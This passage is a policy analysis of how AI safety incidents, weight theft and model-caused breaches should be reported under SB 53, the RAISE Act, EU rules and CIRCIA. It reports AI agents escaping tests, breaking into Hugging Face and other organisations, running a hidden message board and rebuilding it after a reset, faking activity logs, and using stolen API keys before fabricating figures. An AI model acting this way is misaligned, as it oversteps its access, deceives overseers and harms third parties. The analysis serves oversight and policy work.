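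### A capability threshold

The two sides could agree to require reports of theft only when the stolen model has dangerous abilities. A law could require a report if the model offers significantly more help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack than the best open model does. Stealing GPT-4 would not meet this threshold, but stealing Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026 almost certainly would have.

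Such a rule would be easier to apply if developers decided in advance whether the theft of each model would be reportable. Frontier developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, so they could record the decision then. After a break-in, staff would only have to establish whether someone had reached the weights. They would not have to argue about the risk of catastrophe while trying to shut out an intruder, or wait for an injury that might never be traced to the theft.

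Treating models that the developer has not yet tested as above the threshold would be the safer default, because a developer's newest model is likely to be its most capable. An independent body such as CAISI or AISI could remove a model from the list once open models were as capable. Otherwise the list would only grow, and officials would receive reports about thefts that no longer mattered.

A threshold would exclude harmless thefts, which can still reveal security weaknesses. An intruder who copied an old model may have been able to reach a new one stored on the same system. Arnold and Llerena would want a report for that reason. If no dangerous model was within reach, a short entry in the developer's quarterly risk summary might be enough.

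Better evidence could move the threshold or make it unnecessary. If open models came to match closed ones within weeks, even on the hardest hacking tasks, there would be little reason to report most thefts as safety incidents. The case for reporting would be stronger if developers kept their best models private for longer. For the worst cases, what matters most is how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, which neither Epoch AI's general index nor AISI's hacking tests measure.

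## Whether it matters that the intruder is the developer's own model

When a developer's own model breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, both companies have something to explain, whereas the theft of a model's weights leaves only one company with a breach. The two explanations require different investigations. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check what the agents had done on the networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

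The developer and the organization its model breaks into may also have different reporting duties. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, breaks into a clinic in Paris and copies patients' records. The clinic would have to tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. If the developer had signed the Code of Practice, it would have promised the AI Office a report within five days. But if the agent broke into a library in Sacramento and read only unpublished catalogue data, California law would probably not require either the library or the developer to report it, because nobody was hurt and no personal data leaked.

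The October 2026 federal guidance on incidents in training and testing also separates the two kinds of report. It tells organisations to meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but asks them to share details of control incidents voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### Actor, target and effect

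A law can classify an event by who acted, by what the intruder reached, or by what happened as a result.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident by its actor. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, as National Law Review explains, while in a control incident an AI agent is the source. An agent's action counts as a control incident only if neither its operator nor an "adversarial source" directed it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Australia may also focus on the actor, since its proposed national rules could require reports of "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026).

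The Code of Practice's rule on exfiltration and laws on personal data depend on what the intruder reached, while SB 53 depends mostly on the incident's effects.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions in 2024 that also depend on effects. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. (Wei and Heim use "hazard" more narrowly, for a flaw in a system.)

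The OECD's scheme calls dangerous events that have not yet hurt anyone "hazards", a category SB 53 mostly lacks. But "hazard" would be too broad as a reporting trigger, because it covers events that "could plausibly lead to" harm. For example, the OECD's automated monitor applied the label to a company reorganisation in *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

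The table applies the three tests to three events, assuming that nobody has yet been injured.

| Test | An outsider steals the weights | A model copies its own weights out | A model enters a third party's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | A person, so it is a security breach but not a control incident | The model, so it is a control incident if nobody directed it | The model, so it is a control incident if nobody directed it |
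| What did the intruder reach? | Weights, so a rule that protects weights applies | Weights, so the same rule applies | Someone else's system, so the answer depends on what it held |
| What was the effect? | No harm yet, so it is at most a hazard | No harm yet, so it is at most a hazard | An incident if the victim's clean-up counts as harm to property, otherwise at most a hazard |

The tests give the most conflicting results when a model copies its own weights. The event belongs with theft if it is classified by what the intruder reached, since the same files have ended up in the wrong place, but with the attack on Hugging Face if it is classified by who acted. It may not yet count as an incident under the test based on effect.

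The strongest reason to care who acted is that a model's behaviour can recur wherever the model runs. Even after a developer shuts down one agent, other copies of the same model may do the same thing. Küsters describes an example from a talk by OpenAI staff, in which OpenAI found its agents using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI reset the board and closed the weaknesses that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. A report that described only the weaknesses would have left out the model's behaviour, which is the most useful information for other developers.

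The actor matters less to the victim. Hugging Face would have had to rebuild the same machines if a person had broken in. In mid-July it also did not yet know who or what was behind the attack, so it could not have applied a test based on the actor.

Such a test can also excuse a developer too easily. Suppose an attacker plants a message that leads a company's agent to steal from a bank. Under the federal definition, this is not primarily a control incident, because an adversary directed the agent. But the agent's developer has still learned that a planted message can make its product steal from a bank, and other customers may be using the same product.

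The duty to report should therefore not depend on the actor alone. A law could require a report if someone accessed a dangerous model's weights or if a model broke out of its limits, and the developer would then identify the actor in the report.

Some drafts already separate the two types of event. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering dividing its main incident-response guidance into a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a federal bill Anthropic has drafted lists a model evading its developer's controls separately from a cyberattack, though the provision is about when the government may block a model. The attack on Hugging Face would fit both headings in each document, which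 is not a problem if an event can have two labels.

### OpenAI's classification of the German wiki

In a statement on September 5, 2026, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces, OpenAI called the takeover of the German wiki an instance of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. It wrote that misalignment in the Hugging Face case had "led to security impact", and that it had therefore followed its usual procedure for a security incident. It later said the wiki activity was not a security incident, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

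The label affected how soon the public heard. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack the day after learning of it. But it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, writing about it in publications such as system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the statement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

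OpenAI also argued that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment". This is largely true when the behaviour causes no serious harm. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but that the episode did not clearly fit the Code's categories of security breach and serious harm. Still, a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owners that its agents have made more than 15,000 edits to their site.

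Whether the episode was a security incident is also debatable. Anyone could edit the wiki, so writing to it was not an intrusion in the usual sense. But thousands of unwanted edits arguably damaged the site's integrity, and researchers found that some agents had tried to exploit its security flaws.

Critics objected mainly to leaving the decision with OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that US transparency laws would not cover such events and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). He wanted legislators to expand the laws. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and another member of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked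 whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, but its denial did not cover executives who aren't lawyers.

On September 16, OpenAI published a procedure for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six of them. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify third parties. The attack on Hugging Face would have been one of these, so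 the cases most likely to have victims are left without a deadline.

One of the six cases shows that a breach can be overlooked when it is reported as something else. A user asked a model to find some earnings figures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the model searched for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for software, and used them without authorisation. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up. OpenAI reported this as misalignment, but if an employee had used the keys, the owner would probably have called it unauthorised access.

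OpenAI has said it hopes its framework will be a first step towards an industry standard. It is also working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Deception, loss of control and ordinary faults

SB 53 uses terms such as "deceptive techniques" and "loss of control" to pick out the misbehaviour that matters. One objection to the term "deceptive techniques" is that applying it seems to require knowing what a model intended, which even its developer may not know.

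According to Küsters, parts of the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents suggest they recognised that their actions were illegitimate, and concealment was not the main problem. METR and Redwood, however, found secret messages and faked activity logs. A lawyer could use this evidence to argue either that the agents broke the rules openly or that they deceived OpenAI.

Such evidence may become scarcer. Nolan reports that OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. If the evidence does become scarcer, a trigger based on intent would be hardest to apply to the most capable models.

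The term "loss of control" does not necessarily involve intent, but it is imprecise. It can mean anything from an agent ignoring one instruction to a developer being unable to shut a model down.

There is a good argument for keeping some terms of this kind, because words such as "deceptive" at least point to something worse than a bug. Software often does things that nobody intended. An agent may delete the wrong folder or email the wrong customer, and if every uninstructed action were reportable, a developer would have to report thousands of ordinary faults. OpenAI found 27 instances of one unreleased model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, and a regulator would have learned little more from 27 separate reports than from one.

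But a law can exclude ordinary bugs, such as an agent emailing the wrong customer, without relying on what the model intended. It could replace "deceptive techniques" with falsifying, deleting or disabling the records the developer uses to monitor the model, and "loss of control" with getting past a login, a network block or another technical barrier without permission. A developer can check for both from its own systems.

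This approach would miss some misbehaviour. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an agent may have permission to use a tool but not for every purpose. For example, a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one anyway, it has exceeded its task without getting past a technical barrier. The broader federal definition covers such cases, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. But whether an agent exceeded its task depends on how clearly somebody described the task.

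A reasonable compromise would require a prompt report when a model gets past a technical barrier or tampers with monitoring, and a periodic summary of cases in which it only exceeded its task. Hoefer treats the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted as a likely control incident, although nobody had hacked the model. Those applications would go into the summary, which seems proportionate because the department never processed them. An agent that emptied a company's bank account would need a prompt report because of the harm, even if it had only exceeded its task, so a law would also need an effects test.

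### Breaches during tests

Many of the known model-caused intrusions happened during tests, and testers often try to provoke bad behaviour. In its July tests, AISI gave agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do. Agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review. These figures do not measure how often commercially available models would misbehave.

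If developers had to report every alarming result, they might run easier tests. SB 53 partly addresses this by not requiring them to report deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. When an agent hacks a simulated bank because a tester asked it to, there is no breach because the bank isn't real. The developer can describe the capability in a risk assessment.

The situation changes when the agent reaches a real bank. Testers can accept the risk of bad behaviour on their own computers, but not on behalf of a company that doesn't know about the test. Nobody expects a car maker to report damage to crash-test dummies, but few people would accept that it was only a test if the car left the track and hit a passer-by.

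The federal agencies did not exclude incidents just for happening during testing. They wrote their guidance mainly for training and evaluation, and CISA said it was particularly relevant to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

A breach should therefore count as a safety incident once the model leaves its test environment, even if it stays within the company's systems. In early July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test and took control of one of the company's internal services. No outsider was affected, so a rule that covered only breaches of third parties would have excluded this warning sign.

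Badly set-up tests are a harder case for a rule based on the actor. Anthropic's models attacked three real organisations after being told to break into a fictional target, so Anthropic could argue that their actions were not "uninstructed". However, the federal agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, which supports counting these attacks. A rule based on what the models reached avoids the argument, because the models entered real systems without the owners' permission.

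It can also be unclear who should report a breach during an outside test, such as those run by Irregular and AISI. An outside tester may notice an escape before the developer does, but SB 53 requires only the developer to report it. Eurasia Review argues that developers, evaluators, cloud providers and users should be able to exchange reports in a common format that covers the assigned task, the boundary crossed and the effects. A law could also require outside testers to tell the developer at once, so that the developer's reporting deadline would start when the tester found the breach.

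## How safety reports and breach notices overlap

One break-in can trigger several reporting duties, and meeting one rarely satisfies another. The duties in New York's RAISE Act are explicitly "cumulative" with those in other laws, according to a guide by IRMI, an insurance publisher. A developer that has sent breach notices must still file a safety report if one is due.

### A theft of weights and user records

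Suppose that one Monday in 2027 a frontier developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its newest model and a file of user records. The file holds names and driver's licence numbers, which the developer collected to verify users' identities. The developer has thousands of users in each of California, New York and the EU. Its shares trade on an American stock exchange, it has signed the Code of Practice, and it counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. The theft has hurt nobody so far. On Wednesday the developer decides that the theft is material to investors.

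The table counts Monday as day 0 and gives the last day for each report.

| Day | Duty | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | GDPR, Article 34 | Affected people in the EU | What happened, the likely consequences, the developer's response |
| 1 | NIS2 early warning | National response team or authority | Any suspicion of a crime or of effects in other countries |
| 3 | NIS2 notification | National response team or authority | A first assessment of how serious the incident is |
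| 3 | GDPR, Article 33 | National data-protection authority | The data and number of people involved, the likely consequences, the response |
| 3 | CIRCIA, once its final rule is in force | CISA | How the intruders got in and which systems they reached |
| 3 | RAISE Act | None | No safety report due |
| 5 | Code of Practice | AI Office | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model, evidence of its role, response, recommendations |
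| 8 | Form 8-K | SEC and the public | Nature, scope and timing of the theft, and its likely effect on the company |
| 15 | SB 53 | None | No safety report due |
| 30 | State breach notices | Affected residents of California and New York | What happened and which data the intruders took |
| About 33 | Code of Practice update and NIS2 final report | AI Office; national response team or authority | New findings; the cause and the remedies |
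| 45 | California breach law | California's Attorney General | A copy of the notice to residents |

By day 8 the developer has sent at least five reports, or six if CIRCIA applies. None of them goes to the offices that receive safety reports in California and New York. The developer must send only one document to a Californian official, a copy of the breach notice, which may arrive as late as day 45 and is about driver's licences. Officials could read the Form 8-K, which is public, but it would describe the theft as a business loss.

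In a real investigation, a developer might find the copied user file on Monday and need another week to establish that the weights had also been taken, so the reporting periods would start on different days. The SEC's four business days would begin when the developer decided that the theft was material, and the AI Office's five days would begin when the developer thought its model was reasonably likely to be involved.

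### Changing one fact at a time

If the intruders took only the weights, and nobody could extract personal details from the model, the developer would not have to notify residents or file either GDPR report. It would then have no duty to report the theft to any Californian official, even if the stolen model could help someone build a weapon. It would have to tell California's Attorney General if the intruders had taken a thousand licence numbers.

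An unlisted developer with no other reason to file with the SEC would not need to file a Form 8-K. Users would still learn that their licence numbers had been exposed, but no duty in the table would clearly require the developer to tell the public that someone had stolen its model. If the intruders had not accessed the user records, only a few government offices might learn of the theft.

A later injury would trigger reporting under the state safety laws. Suppose that on day 90 the developer learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital and injured a patient. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so it is a critical safety incident. New York's report is due on day 93. California's is due on day 105, which is 100 days after the deadline for the first report to the AI Office. If the developer finds that more people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable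 authority.

The developer's own model could also copy the same files to an outside computer without being told to. The Code's five-day rule explicitly covers this. The GDPR probably still applies, because a breach of personal data can be accidental. It is less certain that California's breach law applies, because it requires an unauthorised person to acquire the data, and perhaps nobody has opened the files.

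If the intruder is a model, a state safety report might be due even if nobody is hurt. The event could fall within the deception category if the model falsified its logs to hide the copying and the event also showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The report would then be due by day 3 in New York and by day 15 in California.

### Accepting one report in place of another

SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own reporting duty. Under the text on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to rely on the federal standard, meeting that standard satisfies California's reporting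 duty, and failing to meet it breaks California law.

The office does not appear to have designated anything, and it has few options. CIRCIA's rule is not in force, and it is meant to protect critical infrastructure, whether or not AI is involved. The October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents is closer in subject. The guidance is voluntary, but SB 53 allows the office to designate guidance, and a developer that chose to rely on it would then be bound to follow it. However, the guidance leaves out thefts by people, which SB 53 covers if they injure someone, so the two are not fully equivalent.

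Designation could also leave California with less information. The federal rule need not require any report to the state, and the state's annual summary covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. New York has a similar clause, but IRMI explains that a developer relying on a federal standard there must send the state a copy of each incident report when it files with the federal authorities.

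CIRCIA has its own exception for organisations that send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. That agency must have an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. The exception might help a developer that does classified military work, because defence contractors with security clearances must already report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, as Mondaq notes. It doesn't cover reports to a state or the EU, so it would not remove the duty to file an AI safety report with either.

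Commenters on CISA's 2024 proposal complained that it took no substantial steps to align CIRCIA with other cybersecurity rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning them in the final rule (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). The final rule's text is still unpublished, so nobody outside the government can check how well it does this.

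### The EU's plan for a single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online portal for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Organisations would use it to report incidents under five sets of rules: NIS2, the GDPR, and the EU's laws on technology in finance, the resilience of critical services, and electronic identification. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) contains the Commission's presentation of the plan to member governments.

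The Commission cited a survey in which 82% of organisations said they had to notify more than one authority after a cybersecurity incident, and 21% said they had to notify five. The portal would give them one place to file, but would not change what they had to report or which authorities received it. In the example of the stolen weights, the developer could file its NIS2 and GDPR reports through the portal, but would still have to meet each deadline.

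AI safety reports are not part of the plan. *Regulatory Simplification*, a commentary by the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included". In February 2026 the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to add the AI Act to the list (*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026)). The request makes sense for a theft of weights, which a developer may have to report to the AI Office, a national cybersecurity authority and a data-protection authority, all within a week. But a shared form would have to cover the model as well as the intrusion, or the AI Office would receive a cybersecurity report with little about safety in it.

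Member governments have since moved away from a single portal. Under the position the Council agreed on October 21, 2026, each country would have its own entry point, with an information point at EU level, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the government chairing the talks, explains that countries wanted to design their entry points around their own institutions. ENISA would write optional open-source software for them, and countries would try to make their systems work with one another.

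Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. *Kraj cookie bannera?*, in the Croatian business publication Lider, reports that members proposed 1,840 amendments to the package and that the lead negotiators want committees to vote before February 2027. The Commission's plan allowed 18 months after the law took effect to build the portal, and up to six more if it did not work properly. If the law took effect in spring 2027, the portal would not be working until late 2028.

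Of these arrangements, only the state clauses on equivalent federal rules currently cover AI safety reports, and they have no effect until a state designates a federal rule as equivalent.

### Reporting during an emergency

The people who understand a break-in best are usually the ones trying to stop it, so reporting can take them away from that work. In its presentation, the Commission warned that companies may focus on their reporting duties instead of limiting the damage, and that duplicate reporting may discourage them from reporting at all.

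The Commission estimated that halving reporting costs would save €41.5 million a year across 160,000 organisations under NIS2, or only about €260 each. That average includes many organisations that have nothing to report in a given year, so it is a poor guide to the cost for a developer whose frontier model has just been stolen. Such a developer can afford lawyers, but few of its engineers can reconstruct what the intruders did, and every report in the first week depends on those engineers.

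Preparation can reduce the duplication. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* advises companies to list the trigger, deadline and contents of every report they might owe, and to rehearse an incident under a lawyer's direction. A developer could also keep one dated record of the facts and write every report from it, because most of the reports in the table need the same core information, such as when the intrusion happened and what the intruders took.

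A report can also help an attacker who obtains it, since one written on day 3 may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Commenters on the CIRCIA proposal objected that it would gather sensitive information from victims. A state safety report is less risky, because a "short and plain statement" need not explain how the intruders entered. The AI Office asks for more, but it does not require an analysis of which safeguards failed until the final report, after the developer has resolved the incident. The Form 8-K is public from the start, though the SEC lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response.

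Early statements may turn out to be wrong or contradict one another. If the developer told the AI Office on day 5 that it had lost the weights, and told investors on day 8 that the intruders had taken "some research files", a shareholder's lawyer who obtained both statements would have an easy case to argue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer amend a report when it learns more, but the first version would still exist. To reduce this legal risk, developers may write as little as the law allows, which would make their reports less useful.

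Police may ask a company to stay silent about a breach while they watch the thieves or prepare an arrest. In the example, California's breach law would let the developer delay its letters to residents. The Form 8-K is harder to delay, because only the US Attorney General can approve it. Without that approval, the thieves could read about the investigation in the filing on day 8, and delaying the letters would have achieved little.

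SB 53's reporting section has no exception for police requests to delay a report. Such an exception is less necessary here because a confidential report to a state agency does not warn the thief. Safety reports thus have an advantage over breach notices, since a government can learn of a theft within days without alerting the public or the thief at the same time.

### What stays confidential

California and New York both exempt safety reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain one with a records request. New York's exemption also covers copies the state shares with other government bodies. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity before sharing a report. New York's office may consider the same risks but does not have to.

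These rules do not keep a report from the officials who enforce the law. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who can sue large developers that break the RAISE Act. California's Attorney General can also handle incident reports, and has already sued OpenAI over its losses of control. An exemption from public-records law does not, by itself, stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. The RAISE Act does not let private citizens sue over violations, but it does not affect their rights under other laws.

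Federal law offers more protection to companies that report cyberattacks. CIRCIA prevents anyone from using a required report as evidence in court, although a plaintiff may prove the same facts by other means. Until the final rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that other organisations can report voluntarily and that a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure. A state that wanted more candid safety reports could copy CIRCIA's rule on evidence, but some facts might then be harder to prove against a careless developer.

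The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this to the GDPR, under which a breach notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice. Reporting gives no immunity, so the Commission can still fine a provider if the facts in its report show that it broke the law. The provider must also keep its records of the incident for at least five years, so an investigator could compare them with the report.

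California's anonymised summary, due each year from January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's yearly summaries begin a year later and must leave out the same information.

It is difficult to keep a developer anonymous when there are so few. If a summary mentioned one theft of weights from one large developer, readers might guess which developer it was from the news. The office could prevent this by describing incidents in general terms, such as "unauthorised access resulting in injury", but other developers would learn nothing about how to protect themselves. A private warning to the developers at risk would be more useful than either summary, but SB 53 does not provide for one.

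### How many reports, and how useful they are

General breach-notification laws produce large numbers of reports because they apply to many organisations. CISA expected the approximately 316,000 organisations covered by its CIRCIA proposal to send roughly 210,000 reports through 2033, or about two for every three organisations. Commenters warned that the proposed definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor events.

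Early experience with the GDPR supports the concern. In September 2018, four months after the regulation took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone of the UK's data-protection authority said it was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting. He also said some organisations were reporting too much. Their caution was understandable, since failing to report a breach can lead to a fine and sending an unnecessary notice takes little effort.

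In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data-protection authorities supported a higher threshold for reporting breaches and a longer deadline. They expected this to reduce the burden on organisations significantly without weakening the protection of people's data. If they are right, many of the reports they receive now do little for the people whose data leaked. According to the Commission's presentation, the deadline would move from 72 to 96 hours because smaller organisations had asked for more time, partly to account for weekends.

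Experience with breach notices applies only partly to AI safety reports. Almost every business holds personal data, while very few have trained a model above SB 53's computing threshold. Even if each frontier developer reported every week, a state agency would receive far fewer reports than a European data-protection authority does. But a vague trigger could lead to the same defensive reporting. A developer that feared a penalty might report every odd log entry as possible deception, and the agency would have to read all the reports to find any that mattered.

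So far the states seem to have the opposite problem. No public count of reports under SB 53 exists, and the best-known incident of the law's first year, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, probably won't be included because the law did not cover it (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The first summary of reports could show that developers have reported other incidents in confidence, or it could be empty or nearly so.

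An empty summary would not show whether developers had no reportable incidents or were not complying with the law. The Office of Emergency Services could help by including how many reports it received from the public and how many reports it judged to fall outside the definition. SB 53 does not require those figures, but its reporting section does not clearly forbid them.
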